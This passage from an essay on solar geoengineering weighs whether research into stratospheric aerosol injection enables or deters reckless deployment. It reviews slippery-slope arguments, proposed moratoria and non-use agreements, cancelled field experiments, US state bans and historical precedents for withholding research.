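Trying to suppress an idea after it has spread can also backfire. Bostrom mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. An adversary who discovers that something is being concealed may infer that it is valuable. If a government suddenly classified its climate models of SAI, its rivals would probably start running their own.

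A detailed design for delivery aircraft comes closer to meeting the conditions. Few people would know it, and another team might need years to reproduce it. Withholding it could delay others, although a government rich enough to fly the aircraft could probably pay engineers to design them. Secrecy would also make it harder for other countries to work out what a programme could do.

Lewis and colleagues recommend looking for options between full disclosure and secrecy, such as checking who gets access to sensitive details, or publishing a result without highlighting how someone could misuse it. The second option seems sensible for most geoengineering research. A modeller can publish all her results, including the favourable ones, without promoting SAI in a press release as a cheap way to fix the climate.

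## Whether research makes use more likely or less

Besides publicity, a research programme produces designs, trained staff, institutions and warnings, all of which could change what governments do. Some of these would make reckless use of solar geoengineering easier, while others would discourage it. The first premise of the argument from predicted misuse is true only if, on balance, research makes a bad response more likely.

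Surveys and economic models give mixed evidence on whether the prospect of geoengineering weakens mitigation. The debate about reckless deployment relies on arguments about how institutions behave and on comparisons with other technologies. There is no direct evidence, because nobody has yet used stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) on a scale that could cool the planet.

### How research could enable deployment

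Research can give people an ability they did not have before. O'Loughlin and Visioni (2025), in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing?*, quote a letter to *The Guardian* in which the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann objected to the larger of Britain's two public geoengineering programmes. They warned that even small trials risk developing technology that somebody else, such as Musk, Trump or Putin, might deploy on a large scale. A lone billionaire is probably the least worrying of these. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to gain control of the planet's temperature. Powerful governments could pay for their own engineering, so other people's research would mainly save them time.

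Critics also fear "institutional momentum", a tendency for projects to continue once begun. Andow (2023), in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*, lists several causes that earlier writers suggested. Dale Jamieson pointed to a cultural habit of developing any technology within reach, and to scientists' wish to keep their projects going. Gardiner added that people like to justify money already spent, and that a new project usually creates institutions whose mission is to promote it. Albert Lin argued that even basic, safe research creates a scientific lobby for development and eventual deployment.

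Such a lobby may be forming. The Reykjavik summit brought together researchers, advocates and funders, some of whom would lose grants or jobs if governments ruled SAI out. But a career in SAI research does not depend on deployment. A modeller can have a successful thirty-year career while the question stays open, and might prefer that to a decision either way. An engineer at a company that will earn money only if SAI is deployed has a much stronger interest in deployment.

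Public money can also make SAI look like a normal policy option. O'Loughlin and Visioni accept that tests of delivery equipment might make people think deployment is certain and only the method is undecided. Rivalry could add to this, because if governments pursue the technology for strategic advantage, as Lazard describes, one country's programme gives its rivals a reason to start their own.

These mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured them. *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research* (Tang 2023) classifies the possible routes from research to deployment and concludes that research could lead to deployment through some of them, but notes that few people have studied how this would happen.

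### How research could deter it

Research can show that a technology is worse than people hoped. Estimates of how much sulfur SAI would need still differ by about a factor of two, so optimists and pessimists can each find a model that supports them. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, attributes about 40% of the disagreement between models to uncertainty about how the particles form and grow. A minister who believes the most favourable model might plan for half the sulfur actually needed. Measurements would make that mistake less likely and would also improve forecasts of damage to the ozone layer and air quality.

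Published findings on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) help threatened neighbours object to a bad deployment. Even confusing results might be useful, because a government that learns how much scientists still don't know is less likely to think of SAI as an easy fix.

However, the deterrent effect depends on what the research finds, and discouraging results aren't guaranteed. Better measurements might show that cooling the planet with SAI costs less than expected. O'Loughlin and Visioni cite a review which found that solar geoengineering would be "virtually certain" to lower the global average temperature, and that nearly all regions would probably end up closer to their old climate than they would with unchecked warming. Research is therefore unlikely to show that SAI doesn't work. It is more likely to reveal side effects, which a selfish government might ignore if they fell on other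 people.

### Cicerone's proposal and Gardiner's reply

If the danger comes from deployment, one solution is to allow research but not use. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, proposed this for geoengineering in a 2006 essay published alongside Crutzen's. He wanted scientists to be free to study geoengineering and publish in peer-reviewed journals, which would weed out bad proposals and encourage good ones, but to agree among themselves on a moratorium on testing and deployment. The public would join the discussion once research had produced some good concrete proposals.

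Gardiner doubts that anyone could keep research and use apart. Big projects tend to get finished once they start, so the best time to stop one may be before anyone has spent money or founded an institute. If journals publish the results, a rogue scientist or government that never joined the moratorium can use them. Gardiner also asks why the rest of humanity should leave the planet's future to a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists. People outside science might have something to say about the aims of the research as well as its use, as they do with stem cells and biological weapons.

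Gardiner objects even to encouraging good geoengineering proposals. He argues that research into the cheapest way to commit genocide would add to knowledge, but that this gives nobody a reason to support it. If geoengineering is an evil, he asks why anyone should look for good ways to do it. This comparison seems unfair to Cicerone, because genocide has no acceptable use, whereas Gardiner himself accepts that geoengineering might be justified in some circumstances.

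Gardiner's worry about momentum is more serious, but its strength depends on the stage of research at which a moratorium begins. Cicerone would have stopped scientists before the first outdoor test, leaving them with only computers and laboratories. A modelling group has little to lose if governments abandon SAI, since it can use the same climate models to study volcanoes or ordinary pollution, whereas a firm with a half-built fleet of aircraft would lose nearly everything. Cicerone's moratorium would therefore have prevented much of the momentum if people obeyed it. But it would have bound only those who agreed to it, and companies have since released particles without asking the scientists' permission.

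### Callies on the slippery slope

In *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope?* (2019), the philosopher Daniel Callies examines the claim that research leads to deployment as a slippery slope argument and distinguishes two versions. Both assume that research into SAI will lead to deployment, and conclude that nobody should do the research. The modest version adds that there are serious moral reasons against deployment. Callies accepts this, but points out that stronger reasons in favour could outweigh them. The decisive version instead adds that the reasons against deployment outweigh all the reasons in favour. Its conclusion follows from its premises, but he doubts both premises.

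He uses two comparisons to dispute the premise that research leads to deployment. In the drug industry, only about one compound in nine moves from research to development, and regulators sometimes block others they judge unsafe. South Africa spent a couple of decades on nuclear weapons research and built a working bomb, then dismantled it. On the claim about moral reasons, he agrees that deploying SAI now would be wrong, because nobody knows enough about its effects. Whether it would always be wrong depends on future conditions and on those effects, which perhaps only more research could reveal.

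The comparisons show that deployment isn't inevitable, but they are less reassuring than they look. Drug companies abandon some compounds because a regulator can stop them, and Callies acknowledges that no such body oversaw geoengineering research when he wrote. South Africa is also an unusual case, since the United States dropped an atomic bomb on a city three weeks after its first nuclear test.

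The argument from predicted misuse requires only that research raise the chance of a bad response by enough to outweigh the benefits, even if deployment isn't inevitable. If SAI had the same one-in-nine chance as a drug compound of getting beyond research, that would still be a large risk when the result might be a severely disrupted monsoon.

Andow makes a similar complaint. He thinks it uncharitable to read the critics as saying that research must lead to deployment. On his reading, they worry that the process leading from research to deployment would not respond properly to moral concerns. Supporters hope governments will learn from research when to stop, but the critics fear that by the time the findings give a reason to stop, the people in charge will no longer be willing or able to do so.

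Andow therefore treats the slippery slope as a precautionary argument. People can be justified in taking precautions against a credible threat of moral catastrophe before they know how likely it is. This strengthens the critics' case and makes it important to know whether the institutions around the research would stop after a bad result. But precaution can also support research, because leaving later generations without a defence against extreme warming is another credible threat. The principle alone doesn't settle which danger to guard against. Andow's conclusion is also compatible with research under strict rules, because he mentions heavy regulation as an alternative to a moratorium.

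### Checkpoints between research and use

Callies suggests three safeguards to help a programme respond to bad news. A regulator could decide whether a project moves from the laboratory to a field trial, and could require anything from a majority to a unanimous vote. One research team could work out the best way to deploy SAI while another looked for flaws in its plans. Members of the public could have a formal role, as a check on insiders who fail to stop research when they should.

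In September 2026 the organisation Reflective published a research roadmap that shows what such checkpoints might look like. It has 45 activities, which Gruener compares to the phases of a clinical trial.

| Phase | What researchers would do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Use models, laboratory studies and existing observations, as they do now |
| 1 | Release about 10 tonnes of sulfur dioxide in total, to watch how particles form and grow |
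| 2 | Make a larger, sustained release, to measure how winds carry the particles around the world |
| 3 | Begin slow "monitored cooling", which they could pause, adjust or reverse |

Before Phases 2 and 3, independent reviewers would check whether the projections had become clearly more precise, whether any scenario would reduce climate risks, and whether the next phase would answer questions that still mattered and could go ahead responsibly. If any answer was no, researchers would repeat the work or stop. Gruener estimates that it would take at least ten years and $370 million to reach an informed decision about Phase 3, and says that the roadmap will have succeeded if it shows that SAI is a bad idea.

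Reflective's plan is a thoughtful answer to the worry about momentum, but it also illustrates the problem. Phase 3, the last step of the research, would cool the planet. That is a form of deployment, so the plan doesn't keep research and deployment separate, as Cicerone wanted. Whoever makes the final check would do so after a decade of work by hundreds of people. The check is useful only if they are free to say no, so they shouldn't depend on the programme for their money or reputation. Reflective leaves the final criteria, and the process for judging them, to independent stakeholders, who haven't yet agreed on either.

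### Iron in the ocean and emissions in Britain

Supporters of research also appeal to history. In *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard* (2021), an article for the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker present two cases in which research did not have the effects that critics predict.

Ocean iron fertilisation is a proposal to remove carbon dioxide from the air. In much of the open ocean, algae grow slowly for lack of iron. Adding iron would make them bloom and absorb carbon, some of which would sink with dead matter and stay in the deep ocean for centuries. When John Gribbin and the oceanographer John Martin proposed this in 1988, it seemed to offer a complete answer to global warming. Critics objected to field experiments on the same grounds as they now object to tests of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI).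 Scientists then carried out more than a dozen experiments, which cast doubt on how much carbon the method would store and raised concerns about side effects. Policymakers and funders moved on to other methods. In a later study, fewer than 10% of experts who favoured combining several ways to remove carbon wanted to include ocean iron fertilisation.

The other case is British climate policy. In 2009 the Royal Society published a report on geoengineering and recommended spending £100 million on research. A parliamentary committee held an inquiry, and the government funded three projects on solar geoengineering. These ended in 2014, and by 2021 nobody had renewed them. Over the same period, Britain's carbon emissions fell by more than 30%. In 2019 it became the first major economy to make a net-zero target legally binding.

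Bodansky and Parker concede that nobody knows what Britain would have done if its government had never heard of solar geoengineering. They call it speculative to suppose that emissions would have fallen further, and think that hearing of it might equally have alarmed ministers into doing more to cut them. They also warn that without experiments, a "cliff edge" would replace the imagined slippery slope, because panicked states might deploy an untested technology.

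### What two cases can show

Ocean iron fertilisation is a good counterexample to the claim that research always leads to deployment, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. But Bodansky and Parker's two cases can't show how often research has bad effects. Even if half of all such programmes ended in misuse, two picked at random would both be harmless a quarter of the time. Bodansky and Parker were also looking for cases that would help answer the critics, so their two successes are even weaker evidence of the usual result.

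The iron experiments show that scientists can discover that an idea is poor and that funders will accept the finding. They don't show what happens after encouraging results, when the temptation to deploy would be greatest. Research on SAI is more likely to produce encouraging results, because volcanic eruptions have already shown that sulfur particles cool the planet.

Britain's emissions are weak evidence about mitigation deterrence. Parliament had made emissions cuts a legal duty in 2008, before the Royal Society's report, and much of the later fall came from closing coal-fired power stations. Three small projects that ended within a few years also barely tested whether research weakens climate policy. They do show that a government can fund research without becoming committed to continuing it.

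Britain has since returned to the subject with far more money, most of it through ARIA. The growing damage from climate change may explain the new funding better than the three projects that finished in 2014, since about ten years passed in between. A critic could still call this a slippery slope, but the government continues to oppose deployment.

### McLaren's response

Duncan McLaren, a researcher at Lancaster University, answered Bodansky and Parker in Issues in Science and Technology's *Solar Climate Intervention*. He thinks they offer a false choice between restricting research and extending it, when the world needs properly regulated research involving many countries. He wants binding international standards, including rules for consulting the public, before the research goes ahead.

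McLaren also finds their evidence one-sided because it concentrates on individuals, whereas politicians and businesses have stronger incentives to seize on excuses for delay. He adds that most models simulate carefully controlled cooling and ignore the technical and political difficulties that would make it impossible in practice, so more research of that kind could make expectations less realistic. He thinks small experiments would not correct this. They can show how a chemical reacts in the stratosphere, but only a global intervention lasting many years could show how the whole climate would respond.

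His point about models seems the most important, because it shows how research could fail to deter even when every calculation is correct. If scientists simulate only wise deployment, their papers will describe a better technology than any government is likely to use. The obvious remedy is to simulate foolish and selfish deployment too, which would give a poor country better warning but might also show a hostile one how to do damage.

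McLaren's demand for binding international standards is harder to assess. They would make researchers more likely to stop when they should. But governments may take decades to agree on them, and if all research had to wait, his middle way would be a moratorium in practice. Bodansky and Parker are also less complacent than he suggests. They say it could be dangerous if a country with high emissions relaxed its efforts, and they support policies that tie work on solar geoengineering to emissions cuts.

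### The balloon that never flew

Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE), one of three early projects funded by the British government, shows how research can lose momentum. Its team planned to hold up a hose with a helium balloon and pump water to a height of one kilometre, according to Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled*. A much larger version might one day have delivered particles to the stratosphere.

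Currie's *Geoengineering Tensions* reports that the project's main funder postponed the launch in September 2011 because the team had not talked enough with the public or discussed the possible impacts. More than 50 campaign groups signed an open letter demanding an end to the project, which they saw as a symbol of a shift from cutting emissions to treating the symptoms. The team cancelled the test in May 2012.

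Matthew Watson, who led the project, gave several reasons for cancelling the experiment. According to Scientific American's *Canceled*, he found it "hard to imagine a more environmentally benign experiment" but thought it premature when nobody had agreed on rules for such work. Two people connected with the project had also applied for a patent on the technology. In a statement reproduced in *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row* (2012), he added that the team needed time to consult people, and that even a delay would amount to cancellation because the results would become less useful as the project went on. The rest of the project continued with laboratory work and computer simulations.

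Both sides can learn from this case. The team stopped even though it had spent money and effort and some of its members had a possible financial interest. The checkpoint worked, even for a test that would have sprayed only water. However, the patent suggests that interests in deployment can form very early. Watson's team said that the patent was meant to protect intellectual property, not to make money. That may well be true, but the patent could later pass to an owner with other purposes.

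Currie worries that the failure of a prominent, well-funded project will discourage later research, because scientists choose their subjects in a competitive market and will see the field as risky. Geoengineering was already a poor career choice for a young academic, because it requires people from several disciplines and hiring committees often care most about publications in one. Public hostility has similarly discouraged research on genetically modified crops in Europe and on stem cells in the United States.

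If Currie is right, protests can keep the scientific lobby that critics fear from forming, but they might also change who does the research. University scientists care about their reputations and usually publish their results. A private company can tolerate unpopularity better and has less reason to disclose flaws in its product. Driving away the university scientists could therefore end the research that deters use while the research that enables it continues.

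### When a small experiment is worth doing

O'Loughlin and Visioni offer a way to decide which outdoor tests scientists should pursue. They distinguish experiments, whose main aim is to reduce a specific uncertainty in climate models, from feasibility tests, which show whether equipment would work. Flying an aircraft to see how high it can go is a feasibility test. SPICE was mostly a feasibility test too, since it would have tested a balloon and a hose.

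They start with a risk register, a chart that ranks each uncertainty by how likely scientists are to be wrong about it and how bad the consequences would be. The uncertainties that score high on both deserve attention first. An experiment should then meet four criteria:

- *Scientific rigour*: other experts have reviewed the design, and nobody has lowered the standard to save time.
- *Safety*: the experiment passes the kind of environmental assessment that would apply to any other.
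- *Usefulness*: it addresses an important uncertainty, and modellers are likely to use the results.
- *Transparency*: the team is open about its purpose and results, and has involved the communities concerned.

One of their hypothetical experiments would release 1,000 kilograms of sulfur dioxide from an aircraft over a polar region. An Icelandic eruption in 2014 emitted more than a hundred times as much within hours, so the experiment would be safe. It would also be useful, because the way the gas mixes behind an aircraft affects how much sulfur SAI would need. But they admit that many people would see it as a rehearsal for deployment.

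Those people would have a point, because finding out how to release the gas so that it spreads properly both improves the models and teaches a future user how to do it. The distinction between experiments and feasibility tests therefore fails in the kind of case that worries Pierrehumbert and Mann. O'Loughlin and Visioni reply that these experiments serve to improve climate models, and that critics should not misdescribe their aims. That is fair, but others can use the results whatever the scientists' aims. The four criteria do not cover misuse. It would be sensible to add a question about whether a result would help a reckless user more than it would help everyone else to judge or resist that user.

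O'Loughlin and Visioni agree with McLaren that small tests can't resolve most questions about the climate as a whole, such as what would happen to the monsoons. But they think the tests can still help by correcting parts of the models that people would use to answer those questions. Gruener estimates that Phase 1 of the roadmap could reduce the uncertainty about cooling per tonne by about a quarter, which would be useful but would leave most of the uncertainty in place.

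O'Loughlin and Visioni offer criteria to help people who already accept solar geoengineering research choose between experiments. They do not try to show that the research is worthwhile, so their criteria do not address the objection that all of it makes misuse more likely.

### A worked example

A simple model shows why the same research can do harm in one situation and good in another. Suppose one government could deploy SAI and cares only about its own gains and losses. Three possibilities are equally likely. If the government does nothing, both it and society get 0.

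| What deployment would do | Payoff to the government | Payoff to society |
|---|---|---|
| Work well for everyone | 4 | 6 |
| Help the government but hurt its neighbours | 2 | −10 |
| Fail badly everywhere | −8 | −12 |

Without research, the government doesn't know which possibility is true. Its expected payoff from deploying is (4 + 2 − 8) / 3, or about −0.67, so it abstains and society gets 0. If research reveals the truth, the government deploys in the first two cases and abstains in the third. Its expected payoff rises to 2, but society's falls to (6 − 10 + 0) / 3, or about −1.33. The research does harm because, without it, the government would have abstained in all three cases.

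Now suppose the government is better protected from failure, so that its payoff in the worst case is −3 instead of −8. Without research, its expected payoff from deploying is (4 + 2 − 3) / 3 = 1, so it deploys. Society's expected payoff is then (6 − 10 − 12) / 3, or about −5.33. Research again leads the government to deploy only in the first two cases, which raises society's expected payoff to about −1.33.

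| Government | Society's payoff without research | Society's payoff with research |
|---|---|---|
| Abstains when ignorant | 0 | −1.33 |
| Deploys when ignorant | −5.33 | −1.33 |

The research and the deployment that follows it are identical in both rows. The rows differ in what the government would have done without the research, so research does harm if the government would have abstained and does good if the alternative was blind use. If nobody knows which kind of government will be in charge, research is better for society when the chance of blind use is above 25%, since a quarter of −5.33 is −1.33. This threshold concerns what governments would do if they learned nothing, so it is separate from the threshold for the chance that they misuse what they learn.

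Even research that looks only for dangers can enable selfish use, by ruling out the risk that held the user back. Suppose scientists find out only whether SAI would fail badly everywhere. If they rule this out, the cautious government expects a payoff of 3 from deploying and goes ahead, even though it might hurt its neighbours.

Opposition to deployment can change this result. Suppose the research also warns the neighbours, who can then sometimes stop the government from deploying in ways that harm them. If they succeed more than 40% of the time, society does better with the research than without it, even if the government would not have deployed without the research. This gives funders a reason to share data with vulnerable countries and help their scientists use it.

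Research can also create momentum that makes use more likely. The model assumes that the government abstains when research reveals a disaster, but Andow's critics doubt this. Each ten-percentage-point rise in the chance that the government would go ahead anyway lowers society's expected payoff by 0.4. If the government would always go ahead, the expected payoff is −5.33, the same as for use without research.

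To apply this to SAI, a funder has to guess what governments would do without further research. O'Loughlin and Visioni think that no government is seriously considering deployment in the near term, so for now governments without the research would not deploy. But a government that faced repeated deadly heatwaves in the 2040s might deploy whatever it had. If Gruener's estimate is right, getting good evidence would take at least ten years, so the funder can't wait until deployment without it looks likely and has to estimate that chance decades ahead. The funder's estimate matters less for a forecast of regional droughts, which could help neighbours to resist deployment, than for an aircraft design, which would mainly help the government that wanted to fly it.

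## Kinds of restriction and who may impose them

A funder who thinks an aircraft design would mainly help a reckless government could refuse the grant, ask for a delay, or campaign for a law that would send the designers to prison. The fifth premise of the argument from predicted misuse requires the remedy to be effective and permissible, which is much harder to show for some remedies than for others.

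### From refusal to prohibition

The table starts with the restriction that needs the least justification and ends with the one that needs the most.

| Restriction | Who decides | Who bears the cost | How easy it is to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal refusal | The scientist | Mainly the scientist, who may lose a job or a grant | Very easy |
| Denial of public funds | Ministers and funding agencies | Applicants, and people who would have used the results | Easy at the next funding round, unless the team has dispersed |
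| Delay | A funder, a university or the team itself | The team, and anyone who needs the results soon | Automatic if the delay has an end date |
| Withheld publication | Authors, journals or governments | Readers, including those who need the results to protect themselves | Easy, since the results can appear later |
| Moratorium on outdoor tests | Governments, or scientists acting together | Every team that wants to run a test, and people who need better forecasts | Hard if everyone has to agree to end it |
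| Legal ban | A legislature | Anyone who wants to do the work, under threat of punishment | Hard, since it takes a new law |

A restriction needs more justification the more people it binds against their will and the harder it is to undo. A scientist who refuses a job binds nobody else, so her conscience is reason enough. Withholding a finished study needs a stronger reason than declining to fund one, because it keeps existing knowledge from people who may have a claim to it, and it also invites the charge of paternalism.

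The order is only approximate. A one-month legal suspension may do less damage than a permanent refusal by the only agency that funds a field, and a delay with no end date can amount to a ban. Reversibility can also favour restraint, since a journal that withholds a design can still publish it later, but cannot recall it once it is in print.

### A proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries apply a proportionality test to laws that limit people's rights. A version for research could have five conditions:

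1. The misuse would be serious, and there is good evidence that it is likely enough to worry about.
2. The restriction would make the misuse noticeably less likely or less harmful.
3. No milder measure would do nearly as well.
4. Whoever imposes the restriction has the authority to do so and answers to the people it affects.
5. The restriction has a date for review, and people know what evidence would end it.

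A legal ban should meet all five, while a personal refusal hardly needs to meet any.

The third condition is easy to overlook because a ban can be better than no restriction and still be the wrong choice. Suppose that misuse would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 10% chance of happening. A permit system cuts the chance to 6% but does 5 units of harm itself, for a net gain of 35. A ban cuts the chance to 5% but does 30 units of harm, for a net gain of 20. Compared with the permit system, the ban prevents 10 more units of expected harm from misuse but does 25 more units of harm itself.

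On the first condition, Winsberg (2020) argues in *A modest defense of scientific research into geoengineering strategies* that opponents of research need to show either that doing the research has bad side effects or that other people will misread the results and act on them. They need to show this because the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information can never lower the expected value of a decision for the person who will use it. Winsberg takes the second possibility from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who opposed research into whether biology explains social inequality. Kitcher argued that a prejudiced society would overrate evidence for the hypothesis and underrate evidence against it, so discrimination would increase when the evidence seemed to support the hypothesis and hardly decrease when it did not.

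A critic of geoengineering could look for a similar asymmetry, in which governments seize on good news about stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) and ignore bad news. Ocean iron fertilisation is evidence against this, since funders moved on after disappointing results. But critics do not have to show that anyone would misread the results, because a selfish government could read them correctly and use them to hurt its neighbours. Winsberg thinks the main dangers are biased research and deployment by a rogue state or a small alliance, and concludes that public research would reduce these dangers more than it would increase them.

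### The non-use agreement

In 2022 Biermann, Oomen and colleagues proposed an international non-use agreement in *Solar geoengineering*. Governments that signed it would make five commitments: to stop their funding agencies from supporting development of the technology, to ban outdoor experiments on their territory, to refuse patents, not to deploy technology that others had developed, and to object when international institutions treat planetary solar geoengineering as a policy option. The last commitment covers assessments by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate science.

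The agreement would treat different kinds of research very differently.

| Activity in a country that signs | What would happen to it |
|---|---|
| Publicly funded development of SAI technology | It would lose its funding |
| Outdoor experiments on the technology, whoever pays | The government would ban them |
| Privately funded development indoors | It could continue, but without patents |
| Ordinary research on climate, clouds and volcanoes | It could continue |
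| Publicly funded modelling of SAI's effects | Unclear |

The last row matters most to the argument from predicted misuse. A model of how SAI would change rainfall in the Sahel does not develop a technology in the ordinary sense, so the agreement would seem to allow it. But Biermann and colleagues would identify the targeted programmes partly by whether their funding requests explicitly aim at planetary geoengineering, and a cautious agency might refuse to fund the model. Biermann and colleagues also expect governments' declarations to reduce the incentives for further research. The *Letter of support for research on atmospheric aerosols* (2023), signed by more than 110 scientists, took the opposite side and called research central to effective governance.

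The proposal does well on the fourth condition, because governments would adopt it openly and Biermann and colleagues want poor countries to have real control over the technology. But the agreement would bind only the countries that signed it, and a government that wanted to deploy SAI recklessly would probably not sign. The agreement might do more to prevent mitigation deterrence, since a minister whose government has formally renounced SAI cannot easily cite it as a reason to delay emissions cuts.

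The main weakness is the fifth condition. Biermann and colleagues leave open whether the agreement would be permanent or temporary, but the campaign's other arguments make it hard to see how it could end. The open letter, *We Call for an International Non-Use Agreement on Solar Geoengineering*, says the risks "can never be fully known". The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), co-written by Aarti Gupta, one of the proposal's original authors, makes a new legal version of the case. It argues that precaution in international law normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable, but that any SAI programme able to provide such evidence would itself impose the risks. If so, no one could ever safely gather the evidence needed to justify lifting the restriction. That may be a good argument for a permanent ban on deployment, but it is weaker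 against small experiments, which can correct parts of the climate models without settling every question about the whole climate.

### The case against a moratorium

Many people who support research on solar radiation management also want a moratorium on deploying it. Just Security's *Why a Global “Moratorium” on Solar Radiation Management Deployment* argues against one, even though it treats deployment as premature. Governments would struggle to agree on what a moratorium covered and when it ended, because some want to prevent stratospheric aerosol injection forever and others only want to reassure the public while research continues. The most irresponsible governments could stay out or ignore it. Negotiations would take years, and the word "moratorium" might discourage research by suggesting that the subject is disreputable.

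Just Security also warns that moratoria tend to become stricter and last longer than their terms require. A 2010 decision on geoengineering under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, only invites governments to consider holding back. It exempts small scientific studies in a controlled setting, but people often describe it as a general moratorium. Campaigners cited it in 2011 even against SPICE's water-spraying test. In 1982 governments agreed to pause commercial whaling pending a review of whale stocks, and that pause has in effect become a ban.

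The alternative proposed in Just Security is for governments, funders and scientists to declare one by one that deployment is premature, while running research programmes with public registers and environmental assessments. This would be quicker than a treaty, but the article concedes that it would not stop an irresponsible government either. The argument therefore shows that a norm would be easier to establish, but not that it would work better. The examples of whaling and biodiversity are also a reason for negotiators to write an expiry date into a moratorium, so that its opponents do not need everyone's agreement to end it.

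### Halstead's argument for delay

John Halstead, who has written on climate change and existential risk, argues for delaying research on stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) for a few decades. He thinks SAI could not be governed unless all the major powers agreed on it, and he doubts they would agree before roughly 4°C of warming, because countries such as Russia might gain from a smaller rise. Even with very high emissions, he puts that much warming at least 50 years away, around 2070. He argues that research in the meantime could weaken mitigation or uncover dangerous new methods, such as particles that stay in the air for much longer than sulfur. He thinks scientists could wait until about mid-century to see how emissions cuts go and still have 20 years to prepare. Halstead had earlier argued tentatively for research mainly on governance.

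His proposal does better on the fifth condition than most calls for restraint, because he names a date and specifies what to look for in the meantime. The estimate of 20 years also seems reasonable, since Gruener thinks good evidence would take at least ten. The weak point is the prediction that nobody will deploy SAI without the major powers' agreement. If it is right, reckless deployment is unlikely anyway, and the case for delay rests on mitigation deterrence and the chance of dangerous discoveries. If it is wrong, a government might act alone in the 2040s, before its neighbours had any forecasts to support their objections. A delay also works only if others wait, and Stardust Solutions wants to be able to deploy by the end of this decade.

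### The end of SCoPEx

The Harvard balloon flight that the Saami Council opposed in 2021 was part of the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* explains that the team planned first to test its equipment, then to release small amounts of calcium carbonate, sulfates or other materials and measure how the particles behaved. No government banned the experiment. According to The Harvard Crimson, the Swedish Space Corporation, which was going to launch the balloon, called off the first flight in agreement with Harvard after consulting experts and stakeholders.

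Shaw and Stock report in *An Update on SCoPEx* that the researchers told their advisory committee in August 2023 that they had suspended work. In March 2024 Frank Keutsch, who led the project, announced that he was no longer pursuing it. He said it was time to focus on other research and that he had learned important lessons about governance and public engagement. Harvard kept its wider geoengineering programme and expected to use the equipment for unrelated work in the stratosphere.

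The cancellation was a poor response to predicted misuse. The results of the first flight would have given a reckless government very little help. Consultation was also available as a milder response to the complaint that nobody had consulted local people. The SCoPEx Advisory Committee (2024) recommended thorough engagement with local communities before any future flight, and clear criteria for deciding whether to launch. But the launch company was entitled to refuse, and people who live near a launch site have a reasonable claim to a say. The worst feature was the lack of an end date, which allowed a postponement to become a cancellation without anyone ruling on the experiment's merits.

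In 2022, before Harvard cancelled its experiment, the company Make Sunsets began releasing balloons filled with sulfur dioxide in Mexico. It stopped there only after the Mexican government said it would prohibit geoengineering. Temple's *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment* quotes Gernot Wagner, who once ran Harvard's programme, as saying that restraint by responsible researchers "gives ample room for irresponsible actors". Harvard's cancellation did not cause Make Sunsets' releases, but it removed a well-supervised experiment and left unsupervised ones.

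### State bans and conspiracy theories

American state legislatures have gone furthest towards prohibition. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (Hester and Segall, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 that would prohibit solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. Most of the other bills failed.

The Florida Legislature's *An act relating to geoengineering and weather modification activities* (2025) makes it a crime to release any substance into the state's air in order to change the weather, climate, temperature or strength of sunlight. The maximum penalties are five years in prison and a $100,000 fine, according to the Florida Senate. Public airports must report every month on aircraft carrying equipment that could be used for such releases. The act has no expiry date. It does not forbid computer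 models or laboratory work, but Hester and Segall warn that some other bills are worded so loosely that they could.

In August 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Are Not a Good Reason to Ban Geoengineering Research* argued that misinformation drives these bills, particularly the false belief that aircraft trails are toxic chemicals the government sprays on purpose. Hester and Segall estimate that about 10% of Americans hold this belief. Hiar's *How a conspiracy-fueled campaign could turn Republicans against weather modification* (2026) describes a campaign that uses lawsuits, donations and social media to influence the debate.

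The objection is correct about much of the movement, but people can support a good law for a bad reason. Florida's ban on outdoor releases resembles the second commitment of the non-use agreement, and the academics who wrote that agreement have no interest in aircraft trails. The conspiracy theory bears on the test's first condition, because a false belief about present spraying is not evidence of future misuse. Some legislators have better reasons. Hester and Segall accept that many people who reject the theory still object to companies altering the atmosphere without anyone's consent, as Make Sunsets did.

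Florida's law still fails the test. Hester and Segall found no documented violations, because nobody had been doing what it prohibits, and a state ban cannot stop particles released elsewhere from spreading around the world. The act also repealed a milder measure, Florida's licensing system for weather modification, under which the state could have required monitoring and disclosure from applicants.

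Hester and Segall propose that states require permits for large releases and let small, supervised studies go ahead. Kenai Peninsula Borough in Alaska passed a similar law in October 2026, after a company's cloud-seeding tests surprised residents. It requires anyone who wants to modify the weather to disclose their plans and seek permission or face a fine. The Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026), which Segall also wrote, praises the law but suggests that it may need a clearer standard for deciding on permits, since officials could otherwise approve everything or nothing.

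### Fission, recombinant DNA and bird flu

In February 1939, weeks after news that uranium atoms could split, the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues in America and France to keep quiet about whether the process released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. He feared that Germany would build a bomb. Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back results, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March, and by April the Americans had published too. A second French paper that month estimated the number of neutrons released, and within days German physicists had alerted their government to the possibility of a bomb.

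A second attempt went better in 1940, when American physicists and journal editors organised a voluntary system for withholding sensitive papers, which wartime secrecy later replaced. One withheld result showed that pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists, relying on a misleading measurement of their own, turned to scarce heavy water instead, which probably slowed them down. But when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a bomb.

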